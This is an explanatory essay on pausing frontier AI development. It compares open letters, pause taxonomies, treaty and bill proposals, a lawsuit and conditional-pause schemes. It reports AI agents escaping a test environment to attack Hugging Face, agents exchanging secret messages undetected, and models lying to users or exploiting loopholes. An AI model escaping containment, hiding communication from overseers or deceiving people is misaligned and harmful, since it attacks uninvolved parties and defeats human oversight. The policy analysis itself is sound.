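# Pausing frontier AI development: whether it is a coherent policy, and how it differs from calls for more study

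## What has been asked for since 2023, and what the words mean

A pause on frontier AI development is a proposed temporary stop to building AI models stronger than those that already exist. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks, whereas older AI systems usually did a single job. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Since then, scientists, campaigners, legislators and the heads of several AI companies have made related requests. Some want development to stop, others want it to slow down or to stop only if a model fails a test, and others want more research while development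 continues.

Opponents often treat all of these as one request. Whether they are the same depends largely on which part of the work would have to stop and on the default rule, meaning what developers may do while a safety question remains unanswered.

### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model, which is what people usually mean by a "training run". The model is a network of simulated neurons, and its "weights" are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During pre-training the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes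 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of a training run is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train the model.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate this with tests until the results meet their specifications. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, content filters and tools that let it carry out long tasks as an "agent". Finally, they deploy the system inside or outside the company and keep monitoring and updating it.

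Companies usually use a model internally before they release it, and outsiders see little of that use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, announced the model on 7 April, and gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. A rule against releasing dangerous models would have allowed this internal use.

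| Stage at which a pause applies | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training above a set amount of compute | New and larger base models | Improvement and use of existing models |
| Post-training | Further improvement of existing base models | Use of finished models |
| Internal use | Staff and AI agents working with an unreleased model | Training, unless another rule covers it |
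| Release | Access for customers and the public | Everything inside the company |

Most pause proposals target pre-training, the first row, because it needs so much hardware that limits on computing power affect it directly. Pausing pre-training alone is now a less complete way to hold capabilities still. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and more data. A company that could not begin a bigger training run could still make its current model considerably better. A pause drafted today therefore has to specify whether post-training counts as training, a question that seemed minor in early 2023.

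### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the letter followed eight days later. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the stop to be public, to include all key actors, and to be verifiable, so that others could check that each lab complied. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

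Much AI work would continue under the letter's proposal, which "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write and adopt shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Research would turn to making existing systems more accurate, more robust and easier to interpret. Developers would also help policymakers set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research.

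Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified some points the letter had left open. Products already on the market would stay there. The Institute suggested training compute as a stand-in for "more powerful than GPT-4", so that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. It also acknowledged that the governance measures on its list would take longer than six months.

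That admission exposes a gap in the proposal. The letter sets a minimum length for the pause and a general standard that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It lacks a resumption condition, which would specify what event or finding ends the pause and who decides that it has occurred. If the six months had passed with the protocols half written, a lab could have argued that it was free to restart training because the minimum period was over, while a critic could have argued that the standard was still unmet. The letter provides no way to decide between them.

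By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Institute conceded that not all signatories agreed with every part of the letter. That autumn the radio programme Marketplace reported in *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* that the pause had not happened. But by then President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety and security.

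### Pause, moratorium, conditional pause, pacing, study

The letter uses "pause" and "moratorium", two of the terms that later debate has tended to treat as interchangeable. A pause is a temporary stop to a defined part of AI development, usually the training of models beyond a stated level. Companies can adopt one voluntarily, as the signatories asked the labs to do for six months. A moratorium is a pause that an authority imposes or that all the parties agree to, and it lasts until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. The signatories wanted governments to impose one if the labs failed to act.

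A conditional pause is a developer's commitment, or a rule requiring it, to stop only if a model fails a specified test or required safeguards are missing. For example, OpenAI's safety policy pledges to halt development if a model reaches a risk level called "critical", until the company can build better controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

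Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve. The main example is the plan that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A forum post, *Deconfusing Pauses Long Term Moratorium vs Slowing AI*, similarly distinguishes slowing AI from a long-term moratorium. It argues that governments can slow AI with ordinary regulatory and economic measures, without waiting for an international consensus, while a long-term moratorium would require an unprecedented degree of international cooperation.

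A call for study requests research, testing methods or standards without itself forbidding development in the meantime. Governments made such a call at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, in November 2023, when they commissioned the report series that Bengio and colleagues later wrote with more than 100 experts. The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes, and companies trained larger and more capable models while the experts were writing it. The report describes the "evidence dilemma" this creates for policymakers. Measures taken early may turn out useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risk in the meantime.

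These requests are easier to tell apart by what they allow by default than by their tone. A pause or moratorium forbids an activity until something changes. A conditional pause allows the activity until a test produces a bad result, and then forbids it. A call for study leaves the activity allowed whatever the researchers find, unless somebody acts on the findings.

In American politics, "moratorium" can also mean a pause on regulating AI. In 2025 members of Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have frozen regulation while leaving companies free to continue development. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were making another attempt that November, circulating language to block enforcement of such laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*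 (2026) describes a later bipartisan draft with a three-year version. A headline about an "AI moratorium" can therefore refer to a pause on AI development or a pause on state AI laws, which are nearly opposite policies.

### The kinds of pause that writers separated in 2023

In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a movement to do good based on evidence, hosted a debate on whether to pause AI. David Manheim tried to define the question in his contribution, arguing that nobody can usefully agree or disagree with a policy that has no details.

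In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) wrote that a moratorium would not affect existing systems, academic research on current models, or safety research that does not involve building dangerous systems. Regulators would sort future models into three groups, much as the European Union's AI Act sorts applications. Low-risk models could go ahead, high-risk models would need approval, and models with unacceptable risks would be banned. Manheim did not specify the exact boundaries between the groups because he thought governments and experts would have to negotiate them.

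He then distinguished several ways of stopping. A voluntary six-month pause by companies might be a valuable signal, but he suspected companies would use it as cover to continue development and delay releases slightly. A halt by one company or one country would not be credible without assurances, and it would favour the least responsible competitors. He thought the option worth discussing was a multilateral moratorium, centred on countries and international corporations, with a standing body able to make decisions as the technology changed. The ban on each dangerous type of model would have no end date, but would relax once safety experts reached a consensus that models of that type were safe enough.

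Manheim said that no concrete pause proposal then existed that he could support, because there were no clear criteria, no agreement among the necessary actors and no reasonable way to monitor compliance. In the interim, he suggested a trigger law. Every country would immediately pass a law that, from 2025, banned training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. The regulator could reject applications. Developers would need a favourable review before training, rather than being free to train by default, so a delay in setting up the regulator would delay them too.

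The blogger Scott Alexander sorted the whole debate into five positions the following month. The table follows Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*.

| Position | What stops, and when | What ends the stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Large training runs, now | A fixed period, such as six months | Rivals catch up, and progress may jump afterwards |
| Surgical pause | The leading developers' work, just before AI becomes dangerous | Their lead over less careful rivals runs out | Nobody may recognise the moment or know the size of the lead |
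| Regulatory pause | Frontier models, while governments prepare | A working regulator that approves models | Overcautious regulators, or AI systems that deceive them |
| Total stop | All frontier development | No planned end | Countries that refuse to join, better algorithms and cheaper chips |
| No pause | Nothing | Not applicable | Safety research gains no extra time |

The organisers could find nobody to argue for the simple pause, which is the one requested in the open letter, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander thought people had signed it as a compromise, to show support for one or another of the positions it lay between. He also wrote that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, in which case the pause would not have delayed any of those runs.

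He also described compute overhang, which is computing power that builds up unused during a pause and could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. AI improves partly because researchers find better algorithms and partly because chips get faster and cheaper. A pause on large training runs would slow progress in algorithms a little but would not slow progress in chips. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use several months of hardware progress at once. Gradual progress gives researchers a chance to find and fix faults in simpler systems first, so by this argument a short pause could make matters worse.

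The surgical pause is meant to keep the benefit and avoid that drawback. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models, so the best time to pause is as late as possible. Alexander reasoned that if the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause should last just under two years. In theory, one leading lab could do this alone by using its lead for safety work.

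Alexander classed Manheim's proposal as a regulatory pause, which he described as lasting only until the agency exists. Manheim's own version was stricter, since the agency would keep banning some types of model after it opened. Similar small differences recurred throughout the debate. In a later reflection that Alexander quotes, Manheim said he was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been, and that many opponents were against something different from what supporters had in mind.

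### Recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident

Some of the 2026 requests came from inside the companies, and much of the change is due to a process called recursive self-improvement. Nolan explains the term as covering AI systems that do a substantial share of the design and training of their successors, so that each generation might build the next one faster than humans could. In the stages set out above, a company finishes a model, uses it internally for coding and experiments, and then uses the results in the next training run. None of this requires releasing the model to the public, and Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up their research, since a release would help competitors. A pause that applied only at release would therefore not stop this process.

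Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of new code in its codebase. Amodei says the field began accelerating drastically around that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors.

The other event behind the new requests took place in July. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Hugging Face contained the intrusion and nobody was hurt, but the agents had attacked targets no one had asked them to attack. One of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

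### Requests by date

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute's letter asks labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- September 2023: Manheim proposes national trigger laws as a step towards an international moratorium.
- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley summit commission a scientific report on AI safety.
- October 2025: Signatories of a public statement call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.
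- July 2026: More than 1,200 AI company employees ask the US government to support work on the tools that a slowdown would need, without asking any company to slow down yet.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk give public support, according to AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). Other technology leaders disagree, and their dispute is the subject of ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).
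- September 2026: US Senate negotiators draft a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
- November 2026: Amodei outlines legislation for frontier companies in a second essay and opposes a general pause.

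## The case for stopping frontier development now

In the 2023 debate, nobody would defend the six-month pause that the open letter had requested. Advocates of stopping frontier development now mostly ask for a stop with no fixed end. They argue that an AI system that escaped human control could do irreversible harm, and that nobody can predict how much training would produce such a system. They conclude that developers have to stop before anyone knows where the danger begins.

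The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, has worked this argument out in detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use it to support a worldwide halt that could last decades.

### Harm that nobody could undo

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most of the risks from advanced AI, including mass unemployment, AI-assisted cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police states that use AI for surveillance. They consider a superintelligence that permanently disempowered humanity a different kind of risk, because nobody could correct the mistake. The AI might then cause human extinction, either to stop people from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing goals unrelated to human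 survival.

Advocates of stopping now argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. Nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Users still find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Advocates reason that if developers cannot fix these easier problems, they are unlikely to fix the harder ones in time.

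Scher and colleagues use a figure of about 10 per cent for the risk of human extinction, which they say many experts hold. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", they write, and they point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. These figures are judgements, since there has never been a superintelligence to provide data. But the argument does not depend on the exact number, because even a 1 per cent chance would be far above what regulators accept from a reactor.

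Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that researches the alignment of superintelligence, and previously held the same post at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, that he expects a sharp change once models pass human level, because people will no longer be able to judge the work they are rewarding. He therefore doubts the objection that failures would appear gradually and developers would correct them, as they have so far. He compared the problem to the board game Go, where a program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, but then loses horribly to a strong one. Human supervisors of a superhuman model would be in the position of the weak opponent.

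Irving also described Sparrow, a model he worked on at Google DeepMind around 2022. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. Irving said he had disagreed in about 2018 with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who was already arguing that good behaviour would carry over as models grew. The Sparrow example supports Irving's view that training can fail to carry over to a new kind of task. But the team could read the poems and retrain the model, so the harm was not irreversible. The main dispute is whether failures in models above human level would be as easy to see and repair. Irving notes that all of the companies' evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent.

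### A threshold that nobody can see in advance

According to Scher and colleagues, "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". Training compute is an unreliable guide to capability because algorithms and data keep improving, so a training run of the same size produces a more capable model each year. They therefore recommend a low limit in their draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level several models had already passed in 2025.

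Tests on finished models could in principle show when the danger was close, but they have not kept up with the models. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, cited in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, pointed out that METR, an independent evaluator, could not measure models' ability to work on their own for longer than about 13 hours.

The Hugging Face incident raised a related worry, that developers may not notice what a model is doing even after they have trained it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, states that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. This is strong evidence of poor monitoring at one company, but weaker evidence that dangerous abilities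 are unpredictable, since better monitoring might have caught the agents on the first day.

The threshold is uncertain, so dangerous abilities might also be several generations of models away. In that case, a stop today would give up years of medical and scientific benefits and prevent nothing during that time. Advocates answer that stopping too late is the worse mistake, because it could end in extinction rather than lost time. Scher and colleagues add that a halt gets harder to monitor the longer governments wait, because chips spread to more places and AI systems may begin to speed up their own development.

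This reasoning supports a stop only if the stop lowers total risk and the harm from delay is smaller than the danger it removes. Irving told 80,000 Hours that if all new training ended, existing models would still bring enormous economic growth, because people have barely learned how to use them. He thought that learning could continue for ten years. He acknowledged that stronger models would do more, and do it more cheaply, but said he would accept that loss in exchange for time to work on safety. Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks of their plan, including the loss of America's lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information and new opportunities for authoritarian governments.

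A pause's effect on total risk depends on who stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

People who consider the risk very high do not all draw the same conclusion. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the chance of an outcome roughly as bad as extinction, or worse, at about 40 per cent, but the letter he signed in July 2026 did not ask for an immediate stop.

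If developers should stop because nobody knows where the threshold lies, they should resume only when somebody does know, or when they could control a dangerous model well enough to prevent a disaster. The passage of time alone cannot establish either, so on this reasoning the condition for resuming has to be a scientific finding, and the six-month minimum in the 2023 letter has no particular justification.

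### Who would stop what

Those who have called for a stop include PauseAI, a group that campaigns for one; Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit; and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. Sanders wrote to three AI companies in August 2026 and introduced a bill in September. In November, a group of non-profits went to court.

| Proposal | Scope | Duration | Resumption condition |
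|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training runs above a compute threshold | No fixed term | Dangerous abilities are absent, or developers can verify safety in another way |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence, in all countries | Potentially decades | Developers can build superintelligence safely |
| Sanders's letter, August 2026 | "AI development" at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, without a definition | Missing | Missing |
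| Sanders's bill, September 2026: pause | Development of advanced AI | Until a new federal department is working | The department has issued safety rules and set up a review process |
| Sanders's bill, September 2026: ban | Superintelligence | Permanent | None intended |
| Hendrycks, November 2026 | The biggest training runs, with exemptions for narrow models | Indefinite | Not tied to a date |
| Lawsuit, November 2026 | The most advanced models of five companies | For the court to decide | For the court to decide |

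PauseAI's condition is hard to apply because the surest way to find out whether a larger model has dangerous abilities is to train it, which the pause forbids. Developers would have to rely on other evidence of safety, such as a theory good enough to predict how a larger model will behave.

MIRI's condition has a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a way to carry out the public statement of October 2025, whose signatories wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". This standard is clearer than the 2023 letter's, but scientists can disagree for a long time about whether they have reached a consensus, so a treaty would need a body with the authority to decide.

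Hendrycks called for a pause at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, which he said the companies had blocked for years. "We're going to need a more blunt intervention", he said. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling access to their existing models and developing specialised systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He wanted them to spend the pause making models more reliable, closing jailbreaks and helping to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Companies could begin this work at once, but finishing it would not reveal at what level of training a model becomes dangerous. Max Hodak, a fellow panellist and co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing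 the pause would require a surveillance state.

Sanders's letter to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, asked them to keep their companies' own promises. In 2023 Anthropic had said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its abilities outran its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta had promised to stop developing any model that reached a critical level of risk the company could not reduce, and OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at a critical level until strong safeguards were in place. "That moment is here", Sanders wrote, citing the Hugging Face attack, reports from Anthropic and Meta that their own models had escaped control in a similar way, and the first use of AI to create new viruses. "Stand by your words. Pause AI development", he told the executives, warning that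 he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not.

The companies had made conditional promises, and Sanders declared that the conditions had been met and demanded an immediate stop. But the companies had defined those conditions by their own safety procedures and risk levels, and Sanders did not go through the conditions one by one. His case was strongest against OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that only days earlier, the company had judged that its model Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but it had no interest in an extended pause, and Altman still intended to release Astra soon.

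To support an immediate pause, Sanders also cited the AI employees behind the July letter, who he said had called for "a pause button". Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted the ability to slow development later, whereas people who call for a pause want development to stop immediately.

### When stopping alone makes sense

Companies often say they cannot stop because their rivals would carry on. They are describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone stopped. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Irving said, "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma". He argued that it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier company to work on making models more capable, because the situation was very dangerous and each person or company that stopped would make it easier for others to stop. He added that this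 was not obvious and depended on how dangerous the situation was.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple model in which two developers each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get 0. If only one builds it, there is a probability p that its AI escapes control and both get the catastrophe payoff D, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets the winner's payoff W and the other gets −W. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI affects the outcome.

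A developer who builds while the other holds back therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W + pD. This is greater than 0, the payoff when both stop, only if p is below W/(W + |D|), where |D| is D without its minus sign. That threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The table below applies the model with winning worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9.

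| What the two developers do | Payoff to developer A if p is 5% | Payoff to A if p is 20% | Payoff to A if p is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A builds, B stops | 0.50 | −1.00 | −9 |
| A stops, B builds | −1.40 | −2.60 | −9 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 | −9 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, A does better by building, regardless of what B does. If the risk is 20 per cent, A should build if B builds and stop if B stops. Each side then wants to stop if it is confident that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. If catastrophe is certain, A loses nothing by stopping, whatever B does.

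In the stag hunt, stopping alone is still a mistake if B will build regardless, because A then gets −2.60 instead of −1.80. Irving's argument works if stopping changes what B does. With a 20 per cent risk, B also prefers to stop once A has stopped, because building alone would give B −1.00, but with a 5 per cent risk B would build. If B would otherwise carry on, then with the payoffs above A gains by stopping first whenever the chance that B follows is above about 31 per cent. So in this model a unilateral stop can be rational well before catastrophe is certain, but A has to believe that B sees roughly the same danger and can tell that A has stopped.

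Some of the model's assumptions favour Irving's position and others count against it. The model has two developers, but the real race has several. Scher and colleagues estimate that China is six months behind, which suggests that one country would gain little by stopping if nobody followed. A developer who thinks the risk is 5 per cent will also behave differently from one who thinks it is 20 per cent. But the model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. According to the post, if the loser's AI can cause one too, stopping alone becomes the best choice across a range of high risks, even if the rival continues.

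Irving was more cautious in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said the right time to slow down was "now", or some time in the past, but when asked whether one company should do it alone, he replied, "I think that's hard." He thought a slowdown might need the agreement of fewer than ten people, including company heads, national leaders and perhaps some people in China, and that one company stopping could bring that agreement much closer. He had not decided whether to restrict research, chips or deployment, and he expected some progress to continue under any slowdown. Mowshowitz did not yet think a company should stop alone, although he was much less sure of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

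### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had already tried to restrict AI by targeting data centers, with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

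*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence broadly. The term covers any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A model that only equalled people at many kinds of office work might meet this definition, though it would fall well short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

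The bill would also outlaw systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, any one of six listed traits is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

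Defining banned systems by a list of traits avoids having to choose a compute threshold, because the list applies to what a model can do, however it was trained. But a developer may find out that a model has a forbidden trait only after training it, when the developer already possesses an illegal system. Reason also objects that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would ban models that companies are using now, because the sponsors said in September that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. His statement is compatible with Reason's objection, since many AI systems have none of the listed traits, but leading general-purpose models probably have at least one.

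The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was working and had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before releasing a model to the public. This proposal has the clearest resumption condition of the requests to stop, because people could recognise when it had been met and a specific body would be responsible for meeting it. But the condition is administrative. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so the department could issue its rules and end the pause while the scientific question that justified it was still open. The department could also take years to set up, which would prolong the pause.

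Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Reason notes that the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on the result. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, said, speaking for himself, that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure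 AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and describes AI as a race that the United States is winning. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggested that even a failed bill would show that Sanders believes the public wants much tougher AI policy. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support in the next Congress. Reason points out that the September bill uses that term once and never defines it, so the sponsors of a narrower bill would have to write their own definition.

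### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Like Sanders, they rely on the companies' own words, in this case their leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. If the court ordered a halt, it could later change or lift the order, so a judge would decide when development could resume.

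## The case for slowing down, or stopping only when a test is failed

Many people who take the risks of advanced AI seriously do not want development to stop today. Some favour a conditional pause, which would let companies continue until a model failed a safety test, and others favour pacing, which would limit how fast companies could proceed. Both policies let developers train new models by default, so each needs a rule that takes effect before a dangerous model does harm.

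### The coordinated pausing scheme

A detailed plan for a conditional pause appeared in September 2023, six months after the open letter. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that whenever one company's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, all frontier developers should stop related work. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or designing biological weapons.
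2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, protects it against theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume the paused work once they have met set safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly build a model with the same ability. This is stricter than the 2023 open letter, which did not call for restrictions on existing products. A company cannot withdraw a model once the public has copies of its weights, so Alaga and Schuett advised developers not to open-source frontier models at all.

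The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop.

| Version | How a pause begins | Why developers would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | A developer finds a dangerous ability and decides to stop | Public pressure |
| Collective agreement | A condition that the developers agreed in advance is met | Their promise to one another |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several companies' models, and one of them fails | Their agreement to pause if any model fails |
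| Law | A test that the law requires finds a dangerous ability | Legal penalties |

Developers could adopt the voluntary version at once, but Alaga and Schuett expected some to skip the tests, because testing takes time and companies want to release models quickly. The collective agreement could break antitrust law, though a shared auditor might reduce that risk.

Alaga and Schuett left open two definitions that any law based on their scheme would have to settle. The first is what counts as failing. They wanted a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but one set too high would let dangerous models through. The second is which models count as "similar". A narrow definition could let a rival keep training a model with the same dangerous ability, while a broad one could stop the whole industry after a single failed test.

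### The argument for waiting until a model fails

A general moratorium stops every model above a chosen line, including models that would have proved safe. A conditional pause causes little delay if dangerous abilities are still years away, because developers carry on until a test finds one. Alaga and Schuett wanted pauses only in rare cases, where acting after the harm would be too late. Their scheme also gives developers a more specific task during the pause than the 2023 letter did, which is to find out why a particular model failed and correct the fault.

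People who disagree about the size of the risk can support the same conditional rule, because a sceptic expects the tests to find nothing and a pessimist expects them to lead to a pause soon. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, in which 93 per cent agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The sample was small, and respondents did not have to agree on what "sufficiently dangerous" meant.

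All of this assumes that the tests work and that developers can stop in time. Westover (2026) doubts both in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Westover criticises an arrangement in which a company must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

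Westover compares stopping only when a test is failed to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may go over it, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Some harm also happens without a company deploying a dangerous model. For example, thieves could steal its algorithms and use them to build one.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies might then go on as before, with the auditors' approval. This objection is stronger against safety cases for very capable models than against tests for a specific ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, because evaluators can observe that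 ability directly.

### What companies promised

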